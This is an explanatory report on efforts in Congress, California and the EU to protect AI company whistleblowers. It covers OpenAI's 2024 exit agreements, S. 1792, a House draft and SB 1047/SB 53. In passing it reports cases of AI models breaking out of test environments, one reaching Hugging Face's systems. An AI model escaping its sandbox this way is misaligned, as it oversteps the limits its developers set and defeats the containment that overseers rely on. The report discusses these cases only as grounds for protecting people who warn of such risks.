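# The lawmakers behind AI whistleblower protections in Congress, California and the European Union

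## How OpenAI's exit agreements brought AI whistleblowers to Congress in 2024

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work. Whistleblower laws mainly forbid employers from retaliating against that person, for example through dismissal, demotion, threats or blacklisting, and they usually give the worker a way to win back a job or lost pay. Since 2024, lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels have tried to extend this protection to people working at companies that build advanced AI.

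In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been asking departing staff to sign both a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) and a non-disparagement agreement. An NDA forbids a person to reveal a company's confidential information but still lets them criticise the company. A non-disparagement agreement forbids that criticism too, even when it relies only on public information.

### The gap in federal law

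Congress has passed whistleblower laws one sector at a time rather than a single statute covering everyone. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives as examples the laws for nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. A worker in private industry has to find a statute that fits both the employer and the kind of wrongdoing, and there was none specifically for AI companies.

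A second difficulty, probably the bigger one for AI, is that private-sector protections generally cover reports of specific forms of wrongdoing, while much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The paper argues that it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" even when no law has been broken, but only if they come from government employees. State laws mostly protect reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception.

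### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned within days of each other. One of them, Jan Leike, at first wrote only "I resigned." Other former employees kept quiet too. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper explained why in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), which described an exit agreement that barred former staff from ever criticising OpenAI or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

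Vested equity is the ownership stake an employee has already earned. At a young technology company, it can be worth far more than the employee's salary, and staff regard it as theirs. OpenAI was therefore offering departing employees something they already owned in exchange for their silence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, refused to sign its exit agreement. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a human. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. Piper wrote that he had to surrender it, but OpenAI later told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so he put the money at risk but may not have lost it. Even though he refused to sign, he was still bound by the confidentiality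 terms he had accepted when he joined.

The company backed down within a week. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known about the provision. Four days later Vox published company documents that cast doubt on his account. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. Yet Kwon had signed a termination letter that gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release or lose their equity. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, which contained similar terms. His signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, but OpenAI did not answer directly when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge.

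The same documents showed how the company pressured departing employees to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days to accept long, complicated papers and pushed back when they asked for more time to find a lawyer. One man who held out then received a different threat. The new papers told him that he could not take part in tender offers, the occasional sales run by the company, unless he signed. Because OpenAI is private, its staff can usually sell their equity only at these sales, so he would have kept his equity but had no way to turn it into money.

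On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also dropped the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and released former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". These concessions were more specific than Altman's apology, but they did not guarantee that former employees could sell in tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as others and that the company did not expect this to change.

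### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, four of whom still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

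The signatories argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold these companies to account while government oversight was weak, but that confidentiality agreements barred them from speaking to anyone except the companies. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

They addressed their four demands to companies rather than to Congress:

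- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism through a person's vested equity;
- a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public if they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

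The last demand is the most contentious because it would excuse a breach of confidentiality. The signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then.

### The complaint to the SEC

Some insiders had meanwhile found a law that did apply, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The rule forbids companies to impede anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. It covers private companies as well as listed ones, as Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* notes, so OpenAI's private status was no defence.

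Anonymous whistleblowers filed formal complaints in June 2024. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, and a copy went to the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who had campaigned against restrictive NDAs for over a decade. The letter became public on 13 July through The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. It contained four main allegations:

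- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret the agreements that themselves contained violations.
- Staff had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

By then OpenAI had withdrawn much of the offending language, but the whistleblowers still wanted enforcement to send a message to the rest of the industry. The SEC had set a precedent in 2015, when it sanctioned the contractor KBR over a confidentiality form even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording. Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation.

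Even a complete victory would have covered only part of the problem, because the rule protects reports to a securities regulator about securities violations. A researcher who thinks that a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to present that fear as a concern for investors. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who warned about the company's effects on children, similarly used the SEC's protections by claiming that Facebook had misled investors, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats*.

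### Three letters from Congress

Five U.S. senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024: Democrats Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, and independent Angus King. They asked him twelve questions, with answers due by 13 August. Most concerned safety testing and security, but several dealt with employees. The senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other provision that could penalise public criticism, including the threat over tender offers, an issue OpenAI had left open in May. They also noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to adopt strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

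Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI had introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" for staff concerns in March 2024, and that its employee handbook now prohibited retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any government agency. He also repeated that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, though NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reported specific exceptions.

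Grassley wrote separately on 1 August 2024, as the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July. He set a deadline of 15 August for three questions:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
- How many requests had it received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and had it permitted each disclosure?
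- How many SEC investigations had it faced in the same period?

The second question addressed the central issue in the SEC complaint. If employees had been asking for permission, the consent requirement was affecting what the government heard, whatever OpenAI's lawyers had intended.

Altman responded the same day on X. He wrote that the company wanted staff to feel comfortable raising concerns, and that in May it had voided both the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, a right he said it had never used. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had voided the non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees", though "all" was probably too strong given the exception for mutual agreements. Grassley's spokesperson told The Washington Post that OpenAI had not yet handed over the documents (*Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's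 not silencing staff*, 2024).

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, had read Kwon's reply when they wrote to OpenAI on 8 August 2024, asking for answers by 22 August. Their questions were the most searching of the three sets. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked whether the handbook or an employee's signed agreement governed if the two conflicted. Their letter misdated the open letter of 4 June to July.

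That last question concerned the weak point in OpenAI's assurances. A company can change its handbook at any time, and a departing engineer who has signed a contract has good reason to worry more about the contract. Warren and Trahan also noted that OpenAI's employees seemed to have raised their safety concerns publicly only after a product had been released. They said they were asking so they could judge whether Congress needed to intervene.

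### The September hearing

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law took testimony from AI insiders on 17 September 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the session, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Saunders, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, who had worked at or overseen OpenAI, Google and Meta.

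Both senators praised the witnesses. Blumenthal called them "insiders who have the courage to come forward", and Hawley contrasted them with the executives who had testified earlier with a large financial interest in what they were saying (transcript in Hendrix, 2024). But neither senator proposed any protection for such insiders in his opening statement. Blumenthal described the framework for AI legislation that he and Hawley had drafted, which was based on licensing, an independent oversight body, watermarking and liability for harm.

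Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February after three years there, told senators at the hearing that if they wanted insiders to talk, they had to make it "safe and easy", with a clear point of contact and legal protection. In his written testimony, he described long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers at the company could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Security this weak may not break any law, so an employee who reported it might well have had no protection.

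Toner had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, who soon returned. She said the experience taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Her written testimony lists six basic measures, including whistleblower protection, transparency requirements and outside audits. She asked for clear legal channels for safety concerns "not covered by existing whistleblower law", a gap that the thirteen signatories had complained of in June.

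Mitchell, a former Google researcher, said that when you consider reporting, "it's you and you alone" against a rich company and its lawyers. Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, pressed for national rules because companies would otherwise face fifty different state laws. California was then debating one such law, Scott Wiener's SB 1047.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced his AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists Hawley and Schatz among the co-sponsors and mentions the letter he sent Altman in summer 2024.

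## Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the related House texts

Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, bars employers from retaliating against people who report certain AI dangers to the government, to Congress or inside the company. He introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, eight months after Saunders and Toner had asked senators for this kind of protection. The bill is ten pages long, and about half of it is definitions.

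### Who may report what, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an "employer" as anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, so banks and hospitals that use AI would have to comply, as well as AI labs. Unpaid advisers and outside researchers are probably not covered, because the definition depends on pay.

Two kinds of report qualify:

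- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. Saunders's account of engineers who could have taken GPT-4 would fit.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

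The danger clause, the most important part of the bill, gives private workers roughly the protection that federal law had reserved for government employees. Workers are protected if they reasonably believe the conduct fits one of the definitions, even if they are wrong.

The clause defines the violation as a failure to respond to a danger, so an engineer who discovers that a model can help design a pathogen and tells her manager the same afternoon may not yet have a failure to report. A court might well protect her anyway, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself. The clause also requires a "specific" danger, and Kokotajlo's loss of confidence in how OpenAI would behave might have been too general to qualify.

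The bill would protect workers who report a problem to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect those who tell a supervisor, or a colleague who seems to have the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, the public or independent safety organisations, so it would not have protected the thirteen people who published the open letter of June 2024. It also does not ban non-disparagement agreements, so a company could still ask departing staff never to criticise it in public, as long as it did not punish them for going to Congress.

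Senator Chuck Grassley seems to have intended this limit. In a 2025 interview that his office published, he said his legislation "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements or ending companies' rights to confidentiality". The bill stops an employer from using a contract to take away the right to report to the listed recipients.

### How a worker would enforce it

A worker who suffers retaliation first files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker may sue in a federal district court, where either side can request a jury trial. A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot force the worker into arbitration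 first.

For the Labor Department stage, the bill uses the procedure from a law that protects aviation workers, found in the U.S. Code chapter *Labor-Management Provisions* (2021). Under that procedure's contributing-factor test, the worker has to show that the report played some part in the punishment, even if the employer had other reasons too. The employer then loses unless it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. This is a heavy burden, since most civil cases require proof only that something is more likely than not.

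Sayidali and colleagues describe a case from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody can prove a dismissal like this was retaliation. Under the aviation test, she would not have to prove that OpenAI's stated reason was false. If her objections counted as protected reports, the timing might be enough to start an investigation, and OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

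Under the borrowed procedure, aviation workers have only 90 days from the retaliation to file a complaint with the Labor Department. S. 1792 makes that complaint the only route to court and sets no filing deadline of its own for it. The two texts together mean that a worker who misses the 90 days would normally lose the court case as well. The bill also allows up to six years for a court action, or three years from when the worker learned the key facts if that comes sooner, but this helps only people who filed their complaint on time and then waited to sue.

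Ninety days is a short deadline for someone leaving an AI company. OpenAI's old exit papers gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release, so a person could use up most of the period deciding whether to sign. The deadline is even harder to meet after blacklisting, because the victim may not discover it for a year. The three-year rule seems designed for people who discover retaliation late, yet the 90 days start when the retaliation happens, not when it is discovered. A worker could argue that Congress would not have written a six-year limit with so little effect. That argument looks weak, because the bill expressly applies the six years only to court actions.

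Another drafting gap is that S. 1792 applies the aviation law's burdens of proof to Labor Department complaints but has no matching clause for court cases. A company could argue that a worker who reaches a jury has to meet a stricter test. Two more sentences in the bill would fix both gaps. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects whistleblowers at listed companies and borrows the same aviation procedure, avoids them by setting its own filing deadline of 180 days and applying the contributing-factor test in court too.

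Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the current proposals, and argue that whistleblower law works when lawmakers tailor it to the industry. S. 1792's provisions on pay are not very tailored. The bill awards workers double their lost wages but does not mention equity, which they would have to recover as ordinary damages or as one of the "other appropriate" remedies left to the Secretary or the court. The bill also does not offer financial awards like those of the SEC's programme, require companies to set up anonymous reporting channels, or oblige any agency to investigate what a whistleblower reports.

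### The sponsors and their reasons

Grassley bases his case for the bill on his long work with whistleblowers, most of them in government. In an interview, he called them "just patriotic Americans" who want the government to obey the law and spend money properly, and said AI insiders had also come to him wanting to expose things that weren't right. As a pro-business Republican, he also had to explain why he was adding a rule for companies, which he did by describing the government as "a referee within the free enterprise system".

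Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, was more concerned with outsiders' lack of information. In his office's release, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), he said that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do. The release links the bill to his Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which has a similar aim. On this view, AI employees are valuable mainly because they can give the government information it cannot get any other way.

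Schatz, who had signed the July 2024 letter to Altman, said the bill would protect people who report "significant dangers, security failures, or breaches of the law". The other original co-sponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. The announcements do not quote these three, though Hawley had praised AI insiders at the September 2024 hearing. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, later became the seventh sponsor, according to BillTrack50's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

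Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, led a companion bill in the House. Obernolte treated whistleblower protection as a national security issue. In the announcement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, he said workers "who report AI security vulnerabilities" must be able to speak up without fear. A year later, he put his name to a draft that left out security vulnerabilities.

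Senator Chuck Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, so he could not schedule a vote on it himself. In 2025, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. They included the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Encode AI and the National Employment Law Project. In their letter, which Grassley's office publicised, the groups argued that insiders' past disclosures had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". That argument supports the danger clause in particular, which was not kept in full in the House.

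### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act

Obernolte next drafted a much larger text with Lori Trahan, who had questioned OpenAI in August 2024. Their discussion draft of 2 June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, combined rules for frontier developers with sections on jobs, cybersecurity and research. Section 113 protects AI whistleblowers and copies most of S. 1792 nearly word for word. It covers the same workers, including contractors, and has the same recipients for disclosures, remedies and ban on waivers. It also repeats both of S. 1792's drafting problems, the 90-day deadline and the missing burden of proof in court.

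Section 113 narrows what a worker may report. It has no category for security vulnerabilities, and its definition of an "AI violation" drops the danger clause, covering only breaches of federal law and related rules.

The rest of the draft makes up for some of this by creating new federal duties and treating a breach of them as a violation. For example, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed outside auditor and could not materially misrepresent facts in the report it files after an audit. An employee who caught the company misrepresenting those facts would be protected, but the definition would not cover an employee who believed that the company was following its safety plan and that the plan was far too weak.

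Another part of section 113 might help that employee. It protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the civil service law, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) and (9). Paragraph 8, the core of the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, covers disclosures about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Paragraph 9 protects conduct such as filing a complaint, testifying or refusing to obey an order that would require breaking the law. It is debatable whether the citation restores the danger standard for private workers.

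Section 113 applies to employers in commerce, so nearly all the people it protects work in the private sector. If the citation helped only government employees, it would do almost nothing, and courts generally avoid readings that leave words without effect. This supports reading the citation as referring to the kind of information disclosed, regardless of who discloses it. That reading would improve on S. 1792 in one way, because paragraph 8 protects disclosure of the danger itself without requiring a failure to respond to it.

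A company's lawyer would answer that paragraph 8 covers disclosures by federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so an engineer at OpenAI cannot make a disclosure "under" it. The lawyer would add that Obernolte had already backed a bill with an explicit danger clause, so its omission from the new definition looks deliberate.

The reading that favours workers is probably the better one, since the citation would have very little effect under the other. But someone deciding whether to risk a career cannot rely on a reading that is only probably right. Even if a court adopted it, paragraph 8 refers to public health and safety and does not mention national security, so a report about weak protection against theft would have to fit under one of its other headings.

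Suppose that, before the Hugging Face incident, an employee had warned a government body that OpenAI's model might break out of its test environment. S. 1792 would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The security category would not help her, because it concerns a person acquiring the technology, not a model getting out. Under section 113, with no federal law yet broken, her protection would depend almost entirely on the citation. Restoring the danger clause to the definition would remove that dependence.

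### Preemption and California's SB 53

The June draft would also have displaced some state law. Section 121 bars states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what happens before release, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model meets the safety thresholds for deployment. The section does not affect state laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, or rules for activities at or after deployment. Section 121 would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, while section 113 has no expiry date.

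This would affect at least part of SB 53, Scott Wiener's 2025 California law on frontier AI, which combines transparency duties with whistleblower protection. It would probably override the duties that govern how a developer assesses a model before release, but not those that apply only once a model is in use.

It is harder to tell whether section 121 would displace SB 53's whistleblower clauses. They regulate how a company treats its staff, not how it trains a model, which suggests that they would survive. But they specifically protect people at frontier developers, so they are not a law of general applicability, and a company facing a claim would have a strong reason to argue that section 121 displaced them. If that argument succeeded, Californian employees would lose a state protection focused on catastrophic risk and would have to rely on section 113, whose danger standard is uncertain.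 California's general whistleblower law would remain because it applies to employers of every kind.

### What happened to the proposals in 2026

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, with four other members, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill drawn from their draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and ongoing assessments among the bill's requirements, but does not mention whistleblowers. Employee protections would have been easy to advertise, so the sponsors had probably dropped section 113 or at least stopped treating it as a priority, although the press release may not cover every provision.

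Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would require companies to report such incidents themselves. This works less well when a company does not recognise an incident or prefers to hide it, and an employee's report would matter most in those cases.

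The sponsors also promised a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting, instead of varying state rules. Whistleblower protection is not on that list, so SB 53's whistleblower clauses might survive even if its transparency duties did not. The concern is that a federal law could displace California's protection without replacing it.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no later action. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, pushed for a committee session in September to amend and vote on the bill. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

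In the Senate, S. 1792 has no recorded action after its referral to committee on 15 May 2025. Grassley and Coons could also pursue the legislation through the annual defence bill, S. 4784. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists their amendment SA 6115 among more than 500 that senators filed that day. The list does not include subjects, and Grassley and Coons also filed a second joint amendment, SA 6444, so the entry alone does not identify the whistleblower text. S. 1792 had covered contractors from the start, so their coverage in an amendment would not have been new.

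The Senate ordered SA 6115 "to lie on the table", meaning it had received the amendment but not debated or adopted it. Such an amendment has no effect unless senators later call it up or the bill's managers include it in a larger package.

As of December 2026, Congress has little time left to pass these bills. Any that have not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. When Grassley introduced his bill, Hansen noted that an earlier one with some whistleblower protections, Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, never got out of committee before the previous Congress ended.

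## Scott Wiener's California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

California already has a whistleblower law for employees in every industry. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports a suspected breach of a law or regulation to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have "reasonable cause" to believe that someone broke the law, but can be mistaken. An employer that retaliates may owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 as well as other remedies.

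The law has large gaps for AI workers. It does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws). The law also makes an exception for trade secrets, which arguably include much of what an engineer knows about an unreleased model, so a company could invoke the exception even against a report of a real violation.

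### SB 1047's whistleblower clause

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied mainly to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. They would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

At first the bill gave whistleblowers little protection. In June 2024 it covered only employees who told the state's Attorney General that a developer was breaking the bill's own rules, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The "Right to Warn" letter had appeared two weeks earlier, and the committee's analysis opened by quoting it at length. Wiener promised the committee that he would keep working on the clause, and its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, helped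 expand it. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), she said that punitive NDAs had left insiders feeling muzzled, and that protection should extend to harms "that we cannot yet predict".

The version that both houses passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), let workers take two kinds of concern to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner:

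- that the developer was violating the bill's safety requirements;
- that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

A critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of similar severity also counted. This second kind of report could also concern models smaller than the very large ones that the rest of the bill regulated.

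The clause protected all of a developer's employees, whatever their job, so a product engineer who came across an alarming test result had the same rights as the head of a safety team. It also protected corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Contractor firms, as employers themselves, also had to comply with it.

The bill also required developers to set up an internal process for anonymous reports and open it to their contractors' employees. Anyone who used it would get a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors would see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for reports about their own conduct. The company would have to keep the records for seven years.

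The explicit ban on retaliation covered only reports to the two state officials. An engineer who told only her manager about a lawful but dangerous model would have had to rely on the rules for the internal process, which mentioned protection against retaliation without detailing it.

### What AI staff and companies said about the bill

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly backed SB 1047 in September 2024, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They included Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI that May. In the passages Axios quotes, the employees argue for safety testing and safeguards rather than whistleblower protection.

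Former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) had made the whistleblower case more directly in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, telling Newsom and legislative leaders that when a developer does something seriously unsafe, its employees "will be the first to know". They also defended the clause as a compromise, since it protected disclosures to government officials but not to the public, which was less than they had demanded in the "Right to Warn" letter two months earlier.

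Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that safety procedures required. He told The Markup that SB 1047 would have either prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The bill would have made it illegal for a developer to ignore its own safety protocol, so an employee could have reported such a case to the Attorney General if the model was large enough for the bill to apply.

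Wiener based his argument for SB 1047 mainly on the companies' incentives. He told legislative hearings that nobody could know who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. This uncertainty is also a reason to protect employees, but Bauer-Kahan made that point more explicitly than Wiener did.

Of the companies, Anthropic objected to the whistleblower clause in the most detail. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to limit the clause to false statements about a safety protocol and failures to follow one. The company argued that broader language could encourage "spurious" reports that leaked intellectual property or had little to do with catastrophic risk. It also wanted contractors excluded, because the wording seemed to cover "anything from data labelers to food vendors".

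The complaint about food vendors had some basis, because the final bill bound contractor firms of every kind, even though it protected individual contractors only if they worked on the risk of critical harm. The legislature could have fixed this by limiting the clause to firms that work on AI models, which would still have covered outside safety testers.

After the legislature amended SB 1047 in August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The company still listed "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse" among its concerns but expected the burden to be manageable.

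Other companies opposed SB 1047 on different grounds. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their long letters to lawmakers. OpenAI warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and asked for federal rules instead. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that the federal proposals OpenAI cited did not protect whistleblowers.

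### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention the whistleblower clause. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards even to basic functions of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on more evidence.

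These objections hardly apply to the whistleblower clause. It would have let employees of a covered developer or its contractors report a danger from a model of any size. It also set no technical standards, and employees' reports could have helped supply the evidence Newsom wanted.

Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. His statement did not mention whistleblowers either, although his office's background notes listed protection for them among the bill's provisions. He said he looked forward to engaging with an expert working group on AI safety that Newsom was setting up.

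### How SB 53 changed before Newsom signed it

Wiener started again in January 2025 with a much smaller bill. The March version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) combined whistleblower protection with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. It protected people who reported a "critical risk", defined as a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, or false statements about how a company managed such risks. The state Senate Judiciary Committee considered the need for stronger protection "clear", given how opaque the models were and how little regulation they faced. When the Senate passed the bill in May, *California Senate advances bill protecting AI whistleblowers* (Miller, 2025) still presented it mainly as a whistleblower measure.

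Newsom's experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published their final report in June. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes them on the value of insiders for "surfacing misconduct, identifying systemic risks, and fostering accountability". According to the newspaper, the group recommended covering contractors and third parties as well as all employees.

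In July Wiener expanded SB 53 into a broader transparency bill. Encode AI (2025), one of its co-sponsors, said the additions drew on the working group's recommendations. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier 2025 version still protected "employees and contractors".

The clause was narrowed between 2 and 5 September, days before the final votes. The new text removed contractors and gave the special protection for reporting danger only to employees who handle certain safety risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The other changes included dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million.

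It is not clear who asked for the whistleblower changes. San Francisco Public Press obtained letters in which opponents objected strongly to the earlier protections, but the Senate did not release any direct communications with Wiener's office. Wiener said he could not recall the details. His spokesman said the senator had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic had asked for contractors to be removed from SB 1047 a year earlier, so it could plausibly have requested the same change here, but so could the bill's opponents.

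Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, and did so before the bill passed, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### Who may report what under SB 53

The final version of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. These sections apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

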